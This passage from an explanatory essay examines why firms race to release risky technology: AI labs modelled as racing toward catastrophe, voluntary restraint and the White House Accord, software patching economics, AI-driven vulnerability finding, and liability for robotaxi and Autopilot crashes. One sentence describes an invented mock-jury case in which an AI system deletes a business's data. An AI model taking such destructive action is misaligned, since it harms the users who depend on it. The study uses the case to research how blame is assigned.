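| Racing, with both forces | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with neither | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

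Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule when Gan removes it first, but only 39% when Gan removes the hazard externality first. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, and either one alone supports little research. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap.

Increasing the number of labs from two to four also shortens the takeoff period from almost 28 months to under 15 and raises the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 81%. The race would disappear if every lab published its capability findings immediately, because no lab could then get ahead and each would bear the full consequences of its own research. Real open-source releases come late and leave much out, so they would only partly remove the race.

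These figures describe a scenario, and Gan states that they are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs devote half their computing power to research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. This method attributes to the contest whatever the other forces in the model can't explain, and the 11-fold increase in the value of a month depends on the same assumption. The common rule is also extreme, since it nearly shuts down capability research. If the rule may delay arrival by at most a year, the best possible result is arrival in 30 months with a 47% chance of catastrophe.

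The contest also matters less when the danger is smaller. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest explains an average of 44% of the gap. Below about 12%, Gan's method no longer works, because the labs would put more than half their computing power into research even without a prize to compete for. AI researchers' median estimates in surveys are 5% to 10%, though these cover catastrophe in general, and Gan argues that the chance should be higher in a full-speed takeoff. Under all these changes, labs still go faster than they would under a common rule, but how much faster, and how much of that is due to the prize, depends heavily on the inputs.

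### When rivals hold back without a rule

A company that fears disaster has its own reason to slow down, so racing is not inevitable. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when that reason is strong enough. In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at its own steady rate as alignment research or public institutions improve. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and it generally becomes more likely the further ahead the leader is.

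"Pacing" means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold. In one of the paper's examples, the threshold rises at half of full speed, so racing adds half a unit of capability per period compared with pacing. A firm's profit rises by 2 for each unit of its own capability and falls by 1 for each unit of its rival's. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 per period than if both pace. If the rival would race anyway, a firm gains 0.5 × 2 = 1 by racing instead of pacing. The danger is measured by the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as costly as the actual, rising rate does. The values 0.5 and 1 divide the possible levels of effective hazard into three regions.

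- Below 0.5, the firms only race. Even two firms that could trust each other completely would rather have the faster growth.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing can last. Two level firms do better if they pace together, but neither wants to slow down against a rival that won't.
- Above 1, the firms can pace together, but a race that neither ever leaves can't last. A firm in the lead gains by holding back for a while, even against a rival that always races.

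The example has an effective hazard of 0.9, which is in the middle region. Two level firms each earn 0.40 per unit of their initial profit if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so racing lowers each firm's earnings by about 14%. If one firm is slightly ahead and expects the other to keep racing, it earns 0.3396 by slowing down until the other catches up and 0.3448 by racing on. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep both firms racing, even though each would earn more if both paced.

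At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Their answers fit the middle region, although executives may also find it convenient to blame their speed on rivals.

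Faster progress in safety, greater danger and more patient firms make pacing easier, but secrecy makes it harder. If a firm can develop a model internally for some time before anyone sees it, it can race unnoticed and build a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out. In the middle region, pacing may then hold only if the rival would find out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators follow a company's internal work, so that its rivals would learn sooner if it sped up.

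### How slow detection and distrust prolong the race

In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms that develop a technology at full speed until they stop for good. The danger in their model comes from further development, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will then prefer to stop too.

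That logic is weaker when a rival is slow to notice that a firm has stopped. Until the rival notices, the firm loses ground and remains exposed to disaster. If noticing takes too long, each firm may keep racing because the other does, and disaster is then certain. In the paper's worked example, this requires an average delay of more than 15 periods, although a disaster would strike on average after only one period of racing, so slow detection alone would rarely be the cause there. When detection is fast, the firms do stop, but each would rather stop second, and they go past the safe stopping point. The shorter the delay, the less they overshoot.

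Distrust is more harmful. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might never stop, whatever the danger. When trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, they may either stop together immediately or race until disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

Moderately fast monitoring could be worse than slow monitoring when firms deeply distrust each other. In the example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news of a stop takes more than 2.3 periods to arrive on average, two rational firms can still stop at an agreed date, because waiting for confirmation would be too dangerous. If the news arrives somewhat faster, each firm prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes attractive once the average delay falls to about 0.56 periods,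 because a rational rival will then respond quickly.

### Slowing down alone

A company that can't get an agreement can still slow down by itself. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% because they have one fewer serious competitor. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same cut would achieve if it bound all three labs.

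Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has tried a much milder version. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (getting the model to behave as intended). The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimates that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of a six-week delay.

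Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its rivals are free to continue theirs. A lab that slows down also does its later research with more computing power, because new chips keep arriving. In Gan's model, halving a lab's research share delays it by only about four months, from 18 months to 22.

The estimate is a forecast, and giving up six weeks requires much less restraint than giving up nearly all capability research for years, as Gan's lab does. The announcement is also evidence against the simplest race models, in which no lab would voluntarily give up time. On Gan's figures, a lab that fell a full six weeks behind would lose nearly 4% of its stake. Either Anthropic cares about safety for reasons beyond its own profits, or it expects to fall much less than six weeks behind. AI companies have also withheld models that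 did badly in safety tests, so race models that assume labs care only about profit probably overstate how hard labs race.

### The White House Accord

The American government has chosen a voluntary agreement that does not limit how fast companies develop AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

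Under the accord described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company agrees to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then examines the company, and an independent committee of its board oversees the results. The accord contains no penalties, though it leaves open the possibility that lawmakers may later turn these steps into law.

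Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because a lab gains as much from a month's lead as it did before. The accord could still reduce the danger if audits lead to more safety work. In the model, raising the share of computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25% at every lab lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The labs use part of the extra safety to go faster, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety effort, a common rule on speed would lower the probability to about 4%.

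That conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that an audit can't change a lab's speed. In practice, a board committee that receives an alarming audit might delay a training run, which the model doesn't allow for. Audits could also show rivals how far each company has got, and that kind of transparency makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's models. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so it does little to reassure a company that its rivals are holding back.

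### Disasters that ruin every firm and accidents that hurt outsiders

All the restraint in these models comes from the assumption that a disaster destroys the firms themselves. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits and note that firms would slow down more readily if they also considered losses to society. A firm that fears losing its whole business has a selfish reason to be careful. It can also expect its rivals to respond if it slows down, because they would be ruined too.

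An ordinary accident during learning provides much less of either, because most of the harm falls on outsiders. The robotaxi company's private cost of $38m is 3.8% of a $1bn stake, or roughly 0.6% for each of the six months the company saves, while each month of lead is worth 2.75% of the stake.

Rivals have even less reason to slow down, because one company's crash doesn't hurt the others and may send them customers. A company that slows down to protect pedestrians therefore can't expect its rivals to follow out of self-interest, as they might if the danger threatened them all. Theories of mutual restraint between AI labs are unlikely to apply to road safety unless the law or customers make each company bear more of the cost of its crashes.

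Some accidents fall between these cases. After a crash that killed many people, regulators might suspend every robotaxi company, including the careful ones. This shared danger, like the one Gan's labs face, would give each company some reason to hold back. But each would count only its own losses from a suspension, so it would still take more risk than is best for the industry as a whole.

### How people behave in a race

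Experimental evidence on this is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them to play companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose a safe move, which took them one step forward, or an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately. Two players earned 2 units each if both were unsafe and 1 each if both were safe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine.

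The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split them. But the winner, or each tied player, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a player who had made unsafe moves half the time faced a 30% risk.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players did not choose unsafe moves significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict how they played. The researchers added the 10% version later.

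The rules help to explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe shares the prize and gets 59 units. One unsafe move wins the whole prize, and even at the 90% maximum it carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 units, while the opponent is left with fewer than 9. A small lead was worth so much that a little unsafe play made sense at every level of risk.

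The researchers then used regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants to look for other patterns. The clearest was that people responded to their opponent. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played safe, the odds that the player's next move would be unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent's last move had been unsafe. People who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe moves later, though this link was weaker in the fullest analysis.

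The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of making an unsafe move by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. When a player's last move had been unsafe and the opponent's had been safe, being ahead did not reduce unsafe play. These findings were exploratory, so they need testing on new data before anyone relies on them.

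A larger limitation is that every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people take fewer risks without one. Each player's unsafe moves also endangered only that player. A developer whose accidents hurt pedestrians has less to fear from an unsafe move, so the experiment may understate the temptation to take risks. On the other hand, the players were strangers in a short game, without the customers, regulators or reputation that might restrain a developer.

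### When rivalry rewards safety

Competition can also make accidents more expensive for a company. A passenger who loses faith in a robotaxi company can switch the same day if two others serve the town, but may keep using it if it is the only one. In the decision rule, rivals therefore raise r, the company's other losses per accident, as well as b. The robotaxi company with $1bn at stake gains $165m from saving six months. If it lost more than about 3.7% of that stake to competitors with each of its four accidents, its losses would exceed that gain and it would wait. Competition may also push software firms to repair faults sooner.

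This works best when customers can see how safe each product is and are the ones in danger, as airline passengers are. Often neither condition holds during the learning phase. A test fleet may have no customers to lose yet, and its early record is too short to show how dangerous it is. The victims may also be pedestrians or the owners of hacked computers, who were never the developer's customers and so can't leave for a competitor. Customers might still leave out of sympathy or fear, but they might also prefer the company whose product works best, which is often the one that started learning first.

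The race models contain a limited version of the same idea. In Fudenberg and Koh's third region, where the danger is high, the leading firm slows down because it has a valuable business to protect. A similar motive could make an established robotaxi company more careful than a start-up with little to lose. The experiment also suggests that caution can spread, since players were less likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had played safe. But companies can only copy caution they can see, and a rival's decision to hold back an unfinished car for another six months is much harder to see than a launch.

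## How cheap repair encourages early release of software

Competition gives a software company a reason to launch early, and cheap repair makes an early launch less costly. A carmaker that discovers a faulty brake has to recall every car and pay for a part and a mechanic's time on each one. A software company writes a correction, called a patch, once and then sends out copies for almost nothing, so the patch costs about the same for a thousand users as for a billion.

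### The patching model

In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) model a firm that decides when to release a program and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. An earlier release reaches customers sooner but contains more faults. A patch costs the firm the same however many customers use the program, so repair brings more benefit for the same money when there are more customers. A larger market therefore favours releasing early with more faults and repairing them later.

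In an invented example, a program will be obsolete on a known date. The firm can release it now, with 100 faults and 30 months of useful life, or test it for six more months and release it with 20 faults and 24 months of useful life. Customers pay $1 for each month of use, minus 10 cents for each fault the firm leaves in place. Patching costs $20,000 per fault, and the firm either patches 90% of the faults soon after release or patches none. The extra testing costs no money.

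| Plan | Price per copy | Cost of patches | Profit on 100,000 copies | Profit on 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, no patches | $20.00 | $0 | $2.00m | $20.0m |
| Release now, then patch | $29.00 | $1.80m | $1.10m | $27.2m |
| Wait, no patches | $22.00 | $0 | $2.20m | $22.0m |
| Wait, then patch | $23.80 | $0.36m | $2.02m | $23.4m |

The firm does best to wait and leave the last 20 faults unfixed if it has 100,000 customers, but to release now and spend $1.8m on patches if it has a million. Early release becomes the better choice at about 277,000 copies. Releasing now without patching is worse than waiting at any market size, so early release makes sense only if the firm also pays for patches.

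The result is different for a physical product if each copy needs a workshop visit costing $20 to repair. Early release with repairs then earns $9 per copy, while waiting and making no repairs earns $22, whether the company sells a thousand copies or a billion. More generally, Arora and colleagues find that market size does not affect the quality of physical goods. When costs are comparable, a software monopolist releases a product with more faults than a maker of physical goods would, but also invests more in support after the sale.

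### Why a monopolist may release too late

In a model by Arora and colleagues, a monopolist releases its program later, and with fewer faults, than would be best for society.

The reason is again market size. A monopolist charges a high price and sells fewer copies than would be best for society, so it spreads the cost of patches over fewer customers. Suppose the firm in the example sells 250,000 copies at its high price but would sell 500,000 at a price that only covered its costs. Early release adds $1.44m to the cost of patching and is worth $5.20 to each customer. With 250,000 copies sold, the extra patching costs $5.76 per copy, so the firm waits. With 500,000 sold, it costs $2.88 per copy, and early release would be better if the additional customers valued it about as much.

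In an earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) extended the model to two rival firms and found that the firm with the more valuable product always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its program has more faults at first, but customers get to use it sooner and the firm spends more on patches. Some of the hurry that competition causes may therefore benefit users, although rivals could also release earlier than is best.

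This favourable conclusion depends on the firm bearing the harm its faults cause. In the example it does, because each fault lowers the price. But the price reflects all the harm only if customers know roughly how faulty the program is and nobody else is harmed. Criminals often use a hacked computer to attack other people's. A firm that doesn't bear the harm from hidden faults or the harm to outsiders may well release too early, even if it is a monopolist.

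### Users as testers

Early release can also make faults cheaper to find, because customers do some of the testing. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) notes that a company's own testers often can't reproduce a fault that depends on a customer's particular mix of hardware and other programs. Automatic error reports record that mix. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was getting 2.5 million crash reports a day by 2010.

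In August and Niculescu's model, users discover faults after release at the rate

q × N × u × (faults not yet found)

where N is the number of users, u is the chance that one user runs into a given fault on a given day, and q is the share of users who send reports. Suppose q × u is one in a million. With 100,000 users, the first report of a given fault takes ten days on average, by which time people have used the faulty program for a total of a million days. With 10 million users, the report takes less than two and a half hours, but the total is again a million days of use. A larger market, like a larger robotaxi fleet, finds the fault sooner but with the same total exposure.

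Exposure after the first report grows with the number of users. If the patch takes ten days, the smaller program adds another million days of faulty use and the larger one adds 100 million. For a program with a very large market, nearly all the exposure comes after the company could have known about the fault, which is a good reason to release to a small group first. August and Niculescu likewise assume that a fault costs the firm less if users find it soon after release, when few people have the program. They also identify cases in which more error reporting makes a later release preferable.

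Developers would have less reason to release software early if faults became much harder to fix with age, as many engineers believe they do. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) tested this belief on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no evidence for it. The study measured the effort needed to resolve an issue, but not the harm to users in the meantime.

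### When the company runs the software itself

Many companies now run their programs on their own computers and give customers access over the internet. *Patching the Cloud* (Choudhary and Zhang, 2015) compares such a company with one whose customers install the software themselves. In this comparison, the company that runs its own software earns more, and its best strategy is to release earlier, with more defects, and to patch a smaller share of them, even though it bears more of the cost of defects.

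Developers may release software early partly because one repair can reach every customer at once. SC Magazine's *It's time to embrace (and prepare for) the shift to the cloud* points out that customers who install their own software must each patch it, whereas one update by the operator covers them all. In the decision rule, running the software raises the developer's share of harm, s, but can also lower the number of accidents, a, so the developer can end up releasing earlier. Robotaxi companies that own their cars and AI companies that run their models for customers are in a similar position.

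### Competition and the speed of repair

Rivals affect how quickly a company patches its software as well as when it releases it. The same security flaw often appears in several companies' products. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared how long patches took when more or fewer rivals shared a flaw. Companies patched sooner when competitors in their own market shared the flaw, and also when companies in other markets did.

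*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), an earlier version of the study, estimates two effects. Competition for customers, who can compare companies and punish the slow ones, brought a patch forward by 52 days on average. The first company to publish a patch also reveals the flaw, which exposes the customers of every company that hasn't yet fixed it. This threat of disclosure brought a patch forward by about 24 days. Sales that were 10% higher were also associated with a patch about two and a half days sooner, as one would expect if a larger market better justifies the fixed cost of a patch.

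These estimates are more than twenty years old and come from observed differences between flaws and companies, so something other than competition may explain part of them. They also measure only how quickly companies release patches. A company under pressure can publish a quick patch that works badly, and the same pressure may have led it to release more faults in the first place.

### When repair can replace prevention

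Repairing a fault after release is as good as preventing it only if someone notices the fault, the fix reaches users before attackers exploit the fault or it causes an accident, the fix works, and any harm in the meantime is reversible. Software often fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

Crashes are easy to notice, but a security flaw may cause no visible trouble until somebody exploits it, so error reports from ordinary users are little help in finding it. Someone has to search for the flaw, and the company has to hope that its own researchers find it before criminals do.

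A patch protects a computer only after it is installed. *The Attack of the Clones*, which tracked updates to ten programs on real computers worldwide, warns that a vulnerable copy can stay open to attack even after the vendor has adopted automatic updates. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* describes why administrators may sensibly hesitate to install a new patch. It may contain faults that make systems unstable, although waiting gives attackers more time.

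Patches can go wrong. Hurley (2022) lists several from 2021, including an incomplete VMware patch that attackers could bypass and five Dell fixes that still left Windows open to deep attacks. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) followed two Microsoft patches that had no known problems when they came out. Users then reported problems, and Microsoft had to issue several more fixes. The inquiry into Waymo's school-bus software fix shows that self-driving software has the same difficulty.

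### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI has made flaws much easier to notice. Language models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The other conditions depend more on people, who kept up unevenly in 2026.

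Microsoft coped well by its own count. In October it fixed 1,413 vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*), more than in all of 2020, the previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). It fixed another 1,093 in November, bringing the year's total above 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier it had averaged about 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many.

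In each of those two months, Microsoft knew of only one flaw that attackers were already exploiting. This suggests that the company usually found its flaws in time, though it can't count attacks that nobody has detected. Customers then have to install the patches, and security experts told Krebs that such large batches put extra strain on corporate security teams. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine, Poireault's outlet, cited the credit-rating company Moody's as saying that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

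Repair has gone much more slowly in open-source software, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its AI models to search important software for flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger of findings in open-source projects marked 217 flaws as fixed. The security firm VulnCheck counted another 4,866 that had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, about 22 for every one fixed (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

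The ratio overstates the failure. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's separate dashboard counts 629 findings for which maintainers have published a fix. That is roughly one in eight of the 5,087 reported flaws. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its harsh tone, and that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own products. Even so, most of the reported flaws have no published fix.

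Not all of the reports describe real dangers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six others as low severity, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Outside security firms hired to check a sample judged 94% of 6,376 findings valid, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. The backlog is therefore a poor measure of damage, but it does show that findings are accumulating faster than people can review them. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws but reviewed only about 6,000, which it blamed on a shortage of people to check them.

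This shortage exposes a limit of the patching model. Sending out a patch costs almost nothing, but someone first has to confirm the fault, write the correction and make sure it doesn't break anything else. In the model, higher sales in a larger market pay for that work. Open-source maintainers mostly give their software away, so more users bring them more reports and little or no extra money. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The counts aren't directly comparable, as internal issues may be simpler, but repair seems to go faster when the organization that finds a flaw also has the staff and incentive to fix it.

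Maintainers may soon have less time to fix flaws. From January 2027, Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for its more serious findings. If it publishes details after 30 days whether or not a fix exists, the deadline will push maintainers to act, but the details will help attackers wherever maintainers are too slow.

AI can also give a company reason to wait, because the company can use it to search for flaws before release. In the invented example, suppose AI cuts the extra testing from six months to one. The program then has 29 months of life and 20 faults at release. After patching, a million copies earn $28.4m, compared with $27.2m for releasing now, so the firm waits the month. Faster detection means that releasing early saves less time, provided the company has enough people to make the repairs.

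### A corrupted file and a struck pedestrian

If a faulty program corrupts a file, the user can restore a backup and perhaps lose an hour's work. The company can then release a patch that stops it from happening again, and make up for the lost hour with a refund. If a faulty robotaxi hits a pedestrian, the company can update every car that night, but the pedestrian is still injured. In the decision rule, a fast patch reduces the number of accidents, a, but not the harm of each one, h.

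Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has a fault that occurs once per 10 million miles, or about every 17 days, and injures someone each time. If the company keeps the cars running during a 30-day repair, it should expect 1.8 more injuries. It can prevent those by taking the fleet off the road, but it then loses a month of service. The maker of an installed program can rarely withdraw it from use in this way. Even an instant repair can't prevent the first injury, so if the cars have 50 such faults, the company will injure about 50 people in finding them all.

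Repair works much better when a fault first appears as a near miss. If a safety driver takes over in time, or the car just stops in an awkward place, engineers can correct the software before anyone is hurt. The case for early road use therefore depends heavily on how many dangerous faults show up harmlessly before they injure someone.

Plenty of the harm software causes is irreversible too. A hospital can patch the flaw that let thieves copy its patients' records, but it can't make those records private again. And a company that has learned from years of patching crashes and corrupted files that it can release early and fix problems later may do the same with products whose failures it can't undo.

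## How liability and insurance divide the cost of accidents

In the decision rule, the developer bears a fraction s of the cost of an accident. Roughly, s is the chance that a victim proves a claim, times the developer's share of the fault, times the fraction of its bill that the developer can pay. If a company loses 60% of the claims over its accidents, bears half the fault in each and pays its share in full, then s = 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.3, the figure in the base example.

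### Proof, contracts and settlements

A victim usually has to show that a fault in the product caused the injury. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that AI makes this hard to prove, because the systems are opaque, keep changing and combine the work of several companies. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The claim, which did not go ahead, also raised the problem of which country's courts and law applied.

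The developer also tends to hold the evidence. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla admitted in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that it should have produced some evidence earlier, but denied holding it back deliberately. Self-driving cars may eventually make proof easier, because a court can use their records to see how a car behaved.

Contracts can move losses onto customers. JPMorgan's customers bear the losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Such terms lower s only for losses to people who accepted them, so they don't protect a robotaxi company from a pedestrian's claim.

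Settlements also keep s below one when proof is uncertain. Suppose a victim suffers $15m of harm and has a 40% chance of winning that sum in court, and a trial would cost each side $1m. The victim expects to gain $5m from a trial and the company expects to lose $7m, so both do better by settling for any amount in between. The company then pays between 33% and 47% of the harm.

### Splitting the fault with a driver or user

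In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury split the fault for a fatal crash between Tesla and the driver supervising Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

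The jury valued the harm at $129m and ordered Tesla to pay its one-third share, about $43m, according to Michigan Public (2025). It also awarded $200m in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to $243m, nearly twice the value of the harm. Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60m, or 47% of that value.

An award larger than the harm can make up for cases in which the company pays nothing. If Tesla paid $243m for half of all crashes like this one and nothing for the rest, it would pay an average of $121.5m per crash, slightly less than the harm. Many similar cases ended in dismissals or settlements, but Tesla's real average can't be calculated from public figures.

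Tesla may still pay less than the $243m verdict. A federal judge upheld it in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory ones (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would cut the total to about $170m. Business groups, including an association of insurers, also backed Tesla because they object to a legal duty to adopt non-standard features in cars, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the appeal as pending. Tesla says a pretrial agreement would reduce what it owes in any case.

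Delay also helps the company. More than six years passed between the crash and the verdict. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year would value a $43m payment due in six years at about $24m today, unless the court added interest.

Jurors may also shift blame from an AI system to the person using it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. After learning that an AI cannot legally bear fault, they divided it again among the other three.

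About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. When the AI was then excluded, some of its share went to the victim or the user rather than the deploying company in 73% of the answers that had blamed it. Part of this is rescaling, which raises every remaining share. But in 27% of the answers, the victim or the user ended up with more than rescaling would explain. One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then changed this to 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user. For a $100,000 loss, the company would owe $30,000, compared with $55,000 if it had taken over the AI's share.

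The participants answered alone online, without a trial or other jurors to argue with. In two of the four cases, the researchers also wrote the story so that the company did nothing to cause the harm. Earlier research found an effect in the opposite direction, with real jurors holding companies to a higher standard than individuals.

### Firms too poor to pay

A developer can't pay more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, a term from Steven Shavell. Suppose the robotaxi company is liable for all the harm it causes but has only $25m, and each accident causes $15m of harm. The first accident costs it $15m, the second costs it the remaining $10m, and further accidents cost it nothing in damages. After four accidents, it has caused $60m of harm and paid for 42% of it.

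The company could cover the claims from the $120m it hopes to gain by launching early, but only if the project succeeds. If the project has an even chance of failing and leaving the company with its original $25m, the expected payment is $42.5m, or 71% of the $60m in harm. A large company with other businesses would pay the full $60m either way. Liability therefore restrains start-ups less than their larger rivals, even when the law treats them the same.

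A rich developer may have to pay a larger share if another party at fault cannot pay. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own part of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any defendant who is partly at fault. That rule would have let the victims in *Benavides* claim the full $129m from Tesla. Some American courts instead divide an insolvent party's share among the others. Nguyen and colleagues note a case in which shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%.

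### A monopolist facing stricter liability

Dawid and Muehlheusser model a single company that develops a self-driving car to compete with conventional cars and adjusts its plans to the law.

1. The company spends money on safety, which adds to a stock of safety knowledge, S. The stock loses 7% of its value each year unless the company renews it.
2. The car's yearly accident rate is 0.12/(0.05 + S). A stock of 1 gives about 11 accidents per 100 cars and a stock of 2 gives about 6. Conventional cars have 7.4.
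3. The company launches the car once it is safe enough for some buyers to pay more than it costs to make and insure against liability. It then sets the price.
4. Each accident does $39,200 of damage. The company pays the fraction s and the car's owner is responsible for the rest.
5. The company chooses its spending and prices to maximise total profit, discounted at 3% a year.

The division of liability between owners and the company would make no difference if owners took full account of what they might owe. Moving a dollar of expected damages from owners to the company would raise its costs by a dollar, but buyers would also pay a dollar more for the car. But insurance and limited wealth protect owners from part of the loss. With the numbers chosen for the American car market, an owner who is responsible for the whole $39,200 acts as if it were about $22,000. A company with no liability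 therefore still bears somewhat more than half the cost of the harm, because buyers pay less for its cars.

Stricter liability makes the cars safer in the long run, because each avoided accident saves the company more money, but it also makes the company wait longer to launch. With no liability, the company launches when its cars have about 12 accidents per 100 cars each year, well above the rate for conventional cars. With a 29% share of liability, it waits a little over seven years, until the rate falls to about nine.

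During those years, though, the company invests less in safety. Safety spending reduces the damages it will owe on cars it sells later, but early on, most of those sales are years away. Liability also lowers the profit on every future car, and buyers who owe less after a crash are less willing to pay for a safer car. The company with no liability has the safest technology for the first eight years, and the company with a 29% share takes 20 years to become the safest.

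If the company's share of liability is above 29%, it never develops the car. Dawid and Muehlheusser chose a cost of safety investment that would put this cut-off between 0 and 100%, so the figure is not a forecast. If the cost were low enough, the company would develop the car even under full liability, and if it were high enough, the company would give up even with no liability.

In this calculation, society does best when the share is zero, meaning the company faces no more liability than makers of conventional cars already do. This result depends on the company having a monopoly. Its high price already keeps sales below the best level for society, and liability reduces them further.

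### Why a safety standard does better in the model

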